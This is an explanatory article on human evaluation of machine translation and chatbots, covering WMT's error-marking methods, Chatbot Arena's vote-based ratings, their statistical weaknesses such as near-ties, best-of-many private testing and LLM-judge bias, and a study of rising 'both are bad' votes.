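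The translators were professionals and had to mark each error, so someone else could check their work, but no answer key exists to prove them right. The judges and the task changed together, so the new ranking can't be attributed to error marking alone.

### One sentence, marked for errors

An error is major if it changes the meaning or makes the translation hard to understand, and minor if the message is still intact, as with an awkward phrase. In the usual weighting, a major error adds 5 points and most minor errors add 1, so a flawless translation scores 0 and lower scores are better. A system's score is its average over all the passages.

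Zouhar and colleagues demonstrate their software with a sentence that begins "Die sehr hungrige Raupe schlüpfte", which means "The very hungry caterpillar hatched". They give the openings of three translations without marking any errors. A translator might mark them like this:

| Translation | Error | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The famished larva hatched | "larva" is vaguer than "caterpillar" | Minor | 1 |
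| The hungry caterpillar hatched | "very" is missing | Minor | 1 |
| The very hungry caterpillar ate | "ate" should be "hatched" | Major | 5 |

The third translation is good English, and a reader who couldn't see the German might well prefer it, but anyone who knows that *schlüpfte* means "hatched" can see that it is wrong. The penalty of 5 also doesn't depend on how good the competing translations are.

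Judges can still disagree. A strict translator might mark "famished" as too formal for a children's story, which would put the first translation behind the second. But the two translators could see that they disagree about one word, which they couldn't tell from scores like 70 and 80.

### A cheaper way to mark errors

MQM is slow, and judges need training in its categories. Error span annotation (ESA) drops the categories. Judges mark each error as minor or major and then give the whole translation a score from 0 to 100. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports that ESA was 32% faster than MQM, and that judges agreed more both with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Asking judges for an overall score as well worked better than calculating the score from the marked errors alone. WMT used ESA in 2024, and in 2025 it used ESA for all but two of the language pairs that people judged.

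However, judges can miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's ESA marks with those of judges who used a different error-marking method. The other judges found 90% of the errors that WMT's judges had marked, but WMT's judges had marked only 21% of the errors that the other judges found. A separate set of ESA marks included 52% of those errors, so the ESA method can't explain the whole shortfall.

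Some of the extra marks may have been fussiness, but there is independent evidence that judges overlook real errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) had judges review and edit existing MQM marks. The marks improved, mostly because the second pass caught errors that the first had missed.

### Marking errors side by side

A judge who sees one translation at a time may also penalise a mistake in one and overlook the same mistake in another. Song and colleagues tested whether showing two translations together would help. Professional translators judged news translations from Chinese to English and from English to German in three formats: they marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and just chose the better of two. The same three translators judged each translation in all three formats.

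The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Consistency is how often a translator who saw the same error in both translations marked it both times.

| | Errors, one at a time | Errors, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
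| Consistency, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |

Translators who only chose the better translation agreed with each other barely more than those who marked errors one translation at a time. Those who marked errors side by side agreed more, especially for English to German, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that neither side-by-side format raised the experts' agreement significantly. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to separate marking because it counted any difference in penalty, however small, as a preference. Separate marking therefore produced ties on only about 7% of pairs, compared with 12% to 19% for the other formats.

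The gain in consistency is much larger, but practice may explain part of it. The translators marked single translations in 2023 and pairs in 2024, so they had already seen the texts when they marked the pairs. Consistency also rose for translations they had never seen side by side, from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the translators' standards in general, but seeing the same texts again could have had a similar effect.

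Just choosing the better translation cost about a third less than MQM. It also ranked the two systems in each pair the same way as MQM, except for one English–German pair where the difference was not significant. So it may be good enough for someone who only needs a ranking.

### Comparison returns to the contests

Zouhar and colleagues extended the idea to ESA. In contrastive ESA, the judge sees several translations of the same document, marks the errors in each and gives each its own score. Under the guidelines, a translation scoring 65 to 80 needs light proofreading, while one scoring 45 to 60 needs substantial revision. Professional translators tried the method on nine machine translations and one human translation from English into Japanese, viewing one to four at a time.

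| Translations on screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per passage | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Average gap between two judges' scores | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average gap between one judge's repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Errors marked per passage | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Weakest system's average score | 58.0 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 66.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing judges three translations at once, which cut judging time by 31% and led to the most agreement between judges. Part of the saving seems to come from judges marking fewer errors, since the time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. Individual judges were no more consistent with themselves than when they saw one translation at a time.

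Scores also depended on the format. Every system scored higher when judges saw its translations alongside others. The weakest system averaged 58.0 on its own, which suggests its translations needed substantial revision, but 68.7 next to one other translation, which suggests they needed light proofreading. The human translation came fifth when judges saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three. The quality of the other translations mattered much less, since a stronger one on the same screen lowered a score by only about half a point. Organisers who use the same format throughout a contest can therefore compare its systems fairly, but they should be cautious about comparing scores with those from earlier years.

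WMT (2026) announced contrastive human evaluation as one of the year's largest changes. Judges now compare translations while they work, but they still give each one its own score. WMT also uses contrastive ESA scores as the standard that automatic metrics have to predict in a companion contest. Under WMT's sampling plan, judges see the weaker systems less and less often, which leaves more effort for comparing the closely matched systems at the top. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the results under the title "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale".

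### What takes the place of an answer key

Translation has no strict answer key, because most sentences have many good translations. But judges can check a translation against the source text, which rules out far more wordings than it allows, and use the definitions of major and minor errors to decide what to look for. Together, the source text and the definitions can largely substitute for a reference answer. WMT said that many language pairs in 2026 would have no human reference translation.

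This probably explains why scoring can match comparison here, and sometimes beat it. How well scoring works also depends on the judges. Crowd workers who gave only an overall score ranked the best systems differently from professionals who marked errors in the same texts.

The two letters about lending money to a brother have no source text. A lawyer could mark a false statement about loan contracts as an error, but a careful yes and a kind no might both be free of errors, and the reader would still have to choose between them. School essays fall in between, because a teacher can mark spelling mistakes but nothing determines what a nine-year-old's story should be about.

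Even in translation, the source text leaves some choices open, such as how formal to be. For the 2026 contest, WMT planned to attach instructions to each text, such as using a formal voice or following a glossary, and to count any failure to follow them as an error. Judges may disagree about whether a social media post sounds better in formal German, but if the instructions require the formal *Sie*, judges can mark every informal *du* as a mistake.

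## Chatbot Arena: a public ranking built from votes

On Chatbot Arena, the public supplies both the texts and the judges, whereas the organisers of a translation contest select both themselves. The research organisation LMSYS opened the website in spring 2023 and collected about 4,700 valid votes in the first week, according to its *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The site later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. On 22 November 2026 its text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes, according to Arena (2026).

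### A battle

Suppose that the man who is thinking of lending money to his brother asks Arena for advice. He types the question in his own words, and the site's software picks two models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". If he can't decide, he can continue the conversation with both. He then presses one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. He learns the models' names only after voting, so that a company's reputation doesn't sway him. An answer can still reveal where it came from. The founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), describes a keyword filter that removes conversations containing names such as GPT or Anthropic.

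Users write their own questions. By January 2024 about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. They wrote in more than 100 languages, though 77% of the conversations were in English. A topic analysis found 600 clusters of questions, the largest with only 1% of the total. Chiang and colleagues expected the voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models.

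Some questions separate models much better than others. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge answers from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. The gap between two models' ratings therefore depends partly on what visitors ask.

### From votes to ratings

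LMSYS at first used the running version of Elo. The ratings varied considerably, so it shuffled the votes into 1,000 different orders and combined the results, as it explained in December 2023. It then switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes at once, with a tie counting as half a win for each side. Arena fixed the scale by giving one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*).

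The founding paper also proposed a way of choosing pairs that makes each new vote as informative as possible. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

√(v/n) − √(v/(n+1))

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and v measures how much those votes vary. This is how much one more vote would narrow the uncertainty. If two pairs have the same v, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to come up as a pair with 400. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate win rates as precisely as random pairing did with 6,800. For the ratings themselves it saved much less, needing 16,400 votes instead of 17,200.

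Arena's current rules are simpler. The policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, typically gives public models an equal chance of appearing, but Arena may show new and leading ones more often. To keep this from skewing the ratings, Arena reweights the votes. The 2024 version of the method divides each vote's weight by the probability of drawing that pair of models. If one pair comes up four times as often as another, each vote on the more frequent pair counts a quarter as much.

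Every rating has a margin of error. Chiang and colleagues tested two ways of calculating it and chose "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley–Terry formula is somewhat wrong. They also proposed a cautious way of ranking models, in which a model's place is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it. One model is clearly ahead of another if the bottom of its error range is above the top of the other's. Models whose ranges overlap can therefore share a place.

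Arena has since added a new source of votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and since 12 May these votes have counted towards the leaderboard. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and a model had an advantage if it came from the same company as the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each bias. With a bonus of b points for the left-hand position, the chance that the model on the left wins becomes

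P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b)/400))

where d is its rating minus its opponent's. The fit estimates b along with the ratings. If the left-hand answer won 52% of the votes between equally strong models, b would be about 14 points, and the formula would credit those points to the position instead of the model.

### The leaderboard in autumn 2026

In early September 2026 two Anthropic models led the text leaderboard. Claude Fable 5 had 1507 points, with a margin of ±5, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 ± 4, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site. With a 2-point gap, the higher-rated model should win about 503 of every 1,000 decisive votes. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(5² + 4²) = 6.4 points, so Fable 5 could plausibly have been ahead by as much as 8 points, or Opus 4.6 by as much as 4.

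The lead then passed to three newer models: Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, Google's Gemini 4 Argon within days, and later Gemini 4 Carbon (杨, 2026, *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三*). The ratings below are from IT之家's summary for the last full week of November. The last column applies the founding paper's cautious rule to them.

| Listed place | Model | Rating | Votes | Place under the cautious rule |
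|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 1 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 1 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 1 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 3 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 4 |

Four models share first place under this rule. Carbon, at the top of the list, is 26 points ahead of Opus 4.7 in tenth, so it should win about 54% of the decisive votes between them. Even Kimi K3, in 22nd place with 1488 points, should win about 44% of its decisive votes against Carbon.

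The order also depends on the kind of question. In the software category, which has about 3.1 million votes, Arena lists Opus 4.7 fifth and Opus 5.5 ninth. Carbon leads Argon there by one point.

### How well the crowd agreed with experts

In the founding paper, Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with the judgements of experts, who were graduate students at Berkeley. The researchers randomly selected battles between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts saw the questions and answers without the models' names and checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per battle.

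| | GPT-4 Turbo v. Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 Turbo v. GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Agreement, crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Agreement, expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, crowd | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate, expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the crowd's votes are of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo won most of these battles, so two judges would often have agreed by chance. Ignoring ties, the crowd and expert 1 would have agreed on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6% of the Llama battles even if their choices had been unrelated. They agreed on 72.8%. The highest agreement rate was 83.1%, compared with about 71% expected by chance. The experts' judgements support the crowd's choice of the better model, but they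 are much weaker evidence that an individual vote is right.

The crowd's votes also gave GPT-4 Turbo a smaller lead over Llama 2 than the experts' votes did. Its win rate of 81.2% with the crowd corresponds to a lead of 254 Elo points, compared with 370 and 329 points for the two experts. Careless votes would have this effect, because they split about equally between the two models and pull the win rate towards 50%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the crowd's extra disagreement to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

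These figures are from early 2024 and involve models far apart in strength. They don't help much in judging votes between today's leading models, where experts might well disagree with one another too.

### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the ratings again. This refitting confirmed every reversal they report, but the search could still miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the ranking.

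Removing two votes from a historical set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes changed which model ranked first. In both votes, a GPT-4 preview model had lost to a much weaker model, once to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and once to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Without those votes, it moved from second place to first, ahead of another GPT-4 preview. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

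Upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence on a model's rating is proportional to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. If a model has a 95% chance of winning and wins, the difference is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If it loses, the difference is 0.95, which is 19 times as large.

| Data | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
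| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The basketball result helps in interpreting the others, because it doesn't suggest that the games were badly refereed. When two competitors are almost level, removing a few carefully chosen results can always reverse their order, whereas removing two votes at random would hardly ever matter. Huang and colleagues' finding is mainly another sign of a near tie. However, margins of error don't fully solve the problem. In some arenas, a model that held first place alone even after allowing for them lost it when a few votes were removed.

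MT-bench, a fixed set of 80 questions with expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues think the carefully written questions and the experts may explain this. MT-bench also included only six models, so the top models may have been further apart.

Attackers could also manipulate the ranking. Huang and colleagues cite work by Rui Min and others in which adding a few hundred votes to 1.7 million could significantly change the top of the ranking. In another experiment they cite, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

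Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, filtering out questions that don't distinguish between models, and checking votes more closely. The rating method am-ELO estimates each voter's reliability along with each model's strength, so that erratic voters count for less. That requires enough votes from each person, and at the 2024 average of fewer than three per user, Arena could learn little about most of its voters. A voter who often disagrees with the majority may also just have different tastes, and giving such votes less weight would make the ranking more stable without making it more valid.

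### Cycles and near-copies

Near-copies of a model can change other models' ratings, but only where the votes depart from the single scale that Bradley–Terry assumes. Among the three letters of advice in the voting paradox, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 20 votes to 10, so all three have the same rating. If we add a near-copy of C that gets the same results as C against A and B and ties with C, 15 votes to 15, each of the four letters takes part in 90 comparisons.

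| | Wins out of 90 | Rating before the copy | Rating with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | −29 |
| B | 50 | 0 | +29 |
| C | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 45 | – | 0 |

B is now 58 points ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind about any of the letters. B gains because it does well against C and now faces both C and its copy. Clone-robust ratings avoid this by making near-copies share the weight of one competitor. If C and its copy each count for half, all the ratings return to zero. Someone still has to decide how similar two models must be to count as copies, and a company could make superficial changes to a copy so that it counts as a separate model.

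On Arena the effect is probably small. A copy changes the other ratings only if the votes contain cycles or similar departures from the rating model, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* found only slightly more cyclical variation than chance would produce. The sibling effect that Bakshi and colleagues found in the two Llama 3 models also barely changed the order of the leaderboard. But small distortions matter more when the ratings are this close, and closely related models are common at the top. In late November, Anthropic's models held fifth through tenth place.

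### Testing many variants and publishing the best

A company can also gain points by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. Suppose that two versions are equally good, with a true rating of 1400, but chance makes each one score either 1390 or 1410. The company publishes the higher score. It gets 1410 unless both versions score 1390, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published score averages

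¾ × 1410 + ¼ × 1390 = 1405

The company gains 5 points on average without improving anything.

With real votes, the size of the error depends on the number of votes. For a version with n decisive votes against evenly matched opponents, the win rate has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, so the rating has a standard error of roughly 347/√n. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000. The table shows how far the highest rating among several equally good versions should exceed their true rating on average, if the errors are independent and normally distributed.

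| Versions tested | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private versions in a single month before releasing its Llama 4 models. They also report that only a few companies knew they could test many versions privately and withhold the scores. The study covered data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after their own experience of submitting models.

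Private testing also gives a company conversations and votes from its models' battles, which it can learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

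"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found that Arena had quietly stopped using 205 of the 243 models in battles, although it listed only 47 as retired. Newer models never meet the retired ones, so the two can be compared only through other models that have met both. That comparison is less reliable if the questions or voters have changed in the meantime.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every private score, set a public limit on private versions, and retire open and closed models at the same rate. They also recommended that it return to choosing the pairs that most reduce uncertainty, and list every model it removes.

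### Arena's reply and its current rules

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the charge of favouritism. It says that any company could submit as many versions as Arena had room for, under a policy public since March 2024, and that Arena had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models. It also disputes a suggestion that private testing could add 100 points. Its analysis puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, reasonably close to the 14 in the table above.

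LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes come in. If the chosen version is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes and then gets 27,000 more, pooling all the votes reduces the excess to about 1.4 points. This seems right, but the correction takes time, and companies get much of their publicity when a new model first tops the list. Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place in late November with only 4,255 votes. When 6 points separate fifth place from tenth, an 11-point advantage also moves a model up several places while it lasts.

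LMArena points out that part of the gain can be real. If some versions are better than others, testing helps the company find the best one, and that version will keep its lead as new votes come in. But a version whose style voters happen to like will also keep its lead, which was the worry about Llama 4.

Some of the dispute is about definitions. LMArena says that open models had a 40.9% share of the leaderboard, not the 8.8% it attributes to its critics. But Singh and colleagues count two kinds of open model separately, with fully open-source models at 8.9% of the data and open-weight models at 29.7%. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena's objection to the training experiment is stronger. ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an LLM judge, so a higher score there doesn't show how much a model would gain with Arena's human voters.

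Arena has adopted the more modest recommendations. It now publishes a list of retired models. If a company tests a model anonymously before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough votes come in after release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it won't stop the test and will publish the score.

But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them without publishing the results. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with the companies. Its policy guarantees that at least 20% of battles will be between public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased one. Companies can therefore still gain the best-of-many advantage, and readers can only roughly allow for it because they don't know how many versions a company tried.

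### Predicted scores and AI judges

Arena collects at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before listing a public model. On 30 July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a predicted rating while Arena collects votes. Arena describes these ratings as calibrated, which should mean they are on the same scale as ratings from human votes and don't run systematically high or low. A good prediction saves time, but it only forecasts what voters will prefer, including any preferences that have little to do with quality.

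Using language models as judges to make such predictions would add another bias. On 30 September 2026 Arena reported that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those responses. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 battles, the model would choose them in 68, which would change a clear loss into a clear win.

The founding paper's small test showed no sign of this. GPT-4 judged battles between GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, and the two weaker models. It gave GPT-4 Turbo win rates of 78.8% and 79.4%, lower than either expert did. But those battles were lopsided, and GPT-4 was not judging its own answers. When the leading models are only a few points apart, even a slight preference for its own answers could put the judge's model first. Human votes on the same answers could be used to estimate and subtract that preference, much as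 Arena does with the advantage of appearing on the left.

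## The "both are bad" button: what a ranking leaves out

If the man who asks Arena about lending money to his brother gets two letters whose advice he wouldn't follow, he can press "both are bad". Of the 1.8 million blind votes that visitors cast between May 2023 and mid-August 2024, 17.0% rejected both answers, and another 18.7% were ordinary ties. A voter who rejects both answers is making an absolute judgement rather than a comparative one, so Arena's records contain both kinds, made by the same people about the same models. Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu used these records in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to test which kind of judgement is steadier over time.

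### The threshold in a vote

Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with three quantities. Two of them, q_a and q_b, are how good each answer seems to the voter. The third is a threshold r, the lowest quality that the voter finds acceptable. Someone turns down both answers if

max(q_a, q_b) < r

and otherwise picks the better one, unless the vote is a tie.

Suppose the two letters of advice seem worth 55 and 65 to the man. With a threshold of 60, he picks the second letter. With a threshold of 70, he rejects both, and the vote doesn't record that he still prefers the second. A vote for one letter is also incomplete, because it doesn't show whether the other was acceptable.

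Voters can start to reject the same two models more often for three reasons. They may raise their thresholds, or they may read more closely and notice more flaws, which lowers the quality they perceive. The answers may also get worse, for instance because people ask harder questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu call voters "pickier" in both of the first two cases, because the two can't be told apart from votes alone.

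A higher threshold could also change the stronger model's share of the remaining decisive votes. That share would fall if the model would have won most of the comparisons that turn into rejections. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu expected it to stay the same. Their reasoning was close to Thurstone's, that people don't need a remembered standard to choose between two answers on the screen.

### The same models, month after month

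To keep the answers as constant as possible, Chen, Zheng and Zhu used only models with fixed versions. These were either open-weight models or dated versions that companies promise not to change, such as gpt-4-0314. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models. The researchers compared each vote only with other votes on the same pair, so the trend can't come from Arena replacing weak models with strong ones.

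| Outcome on the same pair | Average | Monthly change, May 2023 to August 2024 | Monthly change, January to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

In the 7.4 months of data from 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair of models rose by about 14 percentage points. These votes replaced decisive votes, while ties hardly changed. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes changed by no more than 1.9 percentage points in either direction, at 95% confidence.

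The share was less steady in 2023. It fell in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of early models, and at its lowest was 9.4 points below its starting level. From December 2023 it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below the starting level. The evidence for a stable order therefore comes mainly from 2024, when people cast 92% of the votes. The share also combines many pairs, so opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out.

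Few pairs stayed on the site for the whole period. Half of the votes were on pairs that people judged for about two months or less, so the long trend combines many short, overlapping stretches. But fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes both in May to October 2023 and in February to August 2024. Rejections rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the rise was about 1.5 percentage points a month, close to the main estimate.

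### Other explanations for the rise

The rise may partly reflect harder questions, but adjusting for the question features in the records lowers it only from 1.71 to 1.63 points a month. Those features are each question's language, whether it involves code or mathematics, and seven tags for traits such as complexity. On easy English questions without any follow-up, the rise was 1.30 points a month. The records don't include the questions themselves, so Chen, Zheng and Zhu couldn't compare verdicts on identical ones. Looking only at questions that many people repeat gives a rise of 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error includes zero.

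They also calculated how much the unrecorded features of the questions would have to matter to explain the whole trend. If all features together explain only slightly more of the votes than the recorded ones do, the unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones. If all features together explain five times as much as the recorded ones, the figure drops to 2.7 times. Harder questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole rise, but they could explain part of it.

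Even a fixed model can behave differently if a company changes its hidden instructions or the limit on its answers. Such changes usually affect answer length, and only eight of the 40 models that Chen, Zheng and Zhu checked passed their test for stable length. Llama 3 70B's answers grew by about 5.9% a month, while Claude 3 Opus's shrank by 3.2%. When both models in a pair had stable lengths, rejections rose more slowly, by 1.16 points a month, but these pairs also come from different periods and include different models.

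The voting page also changed, with 56 edits to its code, eleven of them large. To rule out a new button or layout as the cause, Chen, Zheng and Zhu looked for a trend within the periods between edits. They found a rise of 2.61 points a month between large edits and 1.03 between edits of any size. Estimates from 28 versions of the analysis ranged from 0.97 to 2.61, and all were statistically significant except the one for repeated questions.

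Harsher people joining the site can't fully explain the rise in rejections, because individual voters also became harsher over time. Among voters seen over at least a month, rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later, the rise was 2.30 points a month, although this rests on only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were harsher too, as their first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to be a rejection for each month later they arrived.

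"The same voter" is approximate because the records identify voters by a scrambled version of their network address. A family may count as one voter, and a person with a phone and an office computer may count as two. People who keep voting for months are also unusual. They made up 6% of the identifiers but cast 29% of the votes.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu think voters became pickier because they got used to better AI. Seeing a strong model in the previous battle didn't make the next verdict harsher, so any such effect must build up slowly. The data can't confirm their explanation, because the average quality of Arena's models rose almost in a straight line, so anything else that grew steadily would fit equally well. The records end in August 2024, and voters may have changed at a different pace since then.

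### Better models and no fewer rejections

The average rating of the models in Arena's battles rose from 823 in May 2023 to 1067 in August 2024. A random model from the August battles would be expected to score about 78% against a random one from the May battles, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

The August figure is probably unusually high. It covers only two weeks, and on 7 August the rejection rate for unchanged pairs jumped by about 9 percentage points while traffic rose by nearly a third. If the jump affected all battles equally, the August figure would have been about 15% without it. The share was also well below 20% in some earlier months, with a low of 13.8%. Rejections may really have declined, but not by much considering how much the models had improved.

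Changing standards can explain the difference. Voters were 17.8 percentage points more likely to reject the same unchanged pair in August 2024 than in May 2023. Subtracting that from 20.6% gives a rough estimate that voters with the standards of May 2023 would have rejected the August 2024 answers about 3% of the time. Even if the shift was the same for all pairs, this estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction.

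These results support using comparison to rank models, because the order held steady while the absolute verdicts drifted. But the order doesn't show that in August 2024 voters found neither answer acceptable in one battle in five. The rejection rate isn't a fixed measure of quality either, since voters would have rejected the same answers less often a year earlier. Within a single period, rejections are still informative. Voters rejected both answers in 20.4% of battles in the weakest third of pairs and in 14.5% of those in the strongest third.

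### Half a win for two bad answers

Arena's early public code gave each model half a win when a voter pressed "both are bad", as it did for an ordinary tie. Later code from 2024, reproduced in the tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), also combined the two kinds of vote. The company has since replaced that software. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announces the package that now calculates the leaderboards, and none of the improvements it lists concerns "both are bad" votes. Arena's log of method changes, which starts in July 2025, doesn't mention a change to how they are counted either. In October 2026, *RSI Arena* described its own ratings as fitted in the same way as Arena's and counted both kinds of vote as half a win. Arena therefore probably still counts "both are bad" as a tie.

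The example below shows what this discards. Each pair of models has 1,000 votes.

| | Strong pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| First model wins | 400 | 400 |
| Second model wins | 300 | 300 |
| Tie | 250 | 50 |
| Both are bad | 50 | 250 |
| First model's wins, counting the rest as half | 550 | 550 |
| Rating gap | 35 points | 35 points |

Voters rejected the weak pair five times as often, but both pairs have the same rating gap. The half wins also shrink that gap. Decisive votes alone would put the first model 50 points ahead, since 400 × log₁₀(400/300) = 50.

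A change in voters' standards can therefore affect the ratings even if their preferences between the models stay the same. Suppose that rejections of the weak pair rise from 250 to 350, and that the first model still wins four decisive votes for every three it loses. It now has about 343 wins, plus half wins worth another 200, for a total of 543, and its lead shrinks from 35 points to 30. The order of the models is much less likely to change than the size of the gaps between them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu calculated ratings with and without the votes that didn't name a winner, and the two sets correlated at 0.999.

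Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database of 128,287 comparisons from Arena, treats the same kind of votes differently. It scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a rejection as 0. In the example, the first model of the strong pair would average 0.525 and the first model of the weak pair 0.425, so the rejections do affect the averages. But a good answer that loses to an excellent one gets the same 0 as an answer nobody would want.

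Some newer votes include no rejections of both answers. When Arena turns an ordinary chat into a battle, it uses only votes that pick one of the two answers and drops the battles that people skip. Skipping because both answers are bad therefore has no effect on the leaderboard.

### What ties reveal about the question

Giving each model half a win for a tie treats the tie as evidence that the two are about equally strong. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested that assumption on three sets of Arena votes, covering text, web search and images. Between 30% and 40% of the battles were draws. Taking the battles in order, the researchers predicted each result from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. They did this once with updates after every battle and once with no updates after draws. They predicted the draws in both runs.

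Ignoring the draws made the predictions slightly better. The average relative improvement ranged from 0.5% to 3.0% across the four rating methods tested, and was 1.1% for Bradley–Terry. On the search data, Bradley–Terry's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of results at random made almost no difference, so the improvement didn't come from using fewer votes. The gain is small, but draws made up a third of the results, and if they really showed that two models were close, discarding them should have made the ratings worse.

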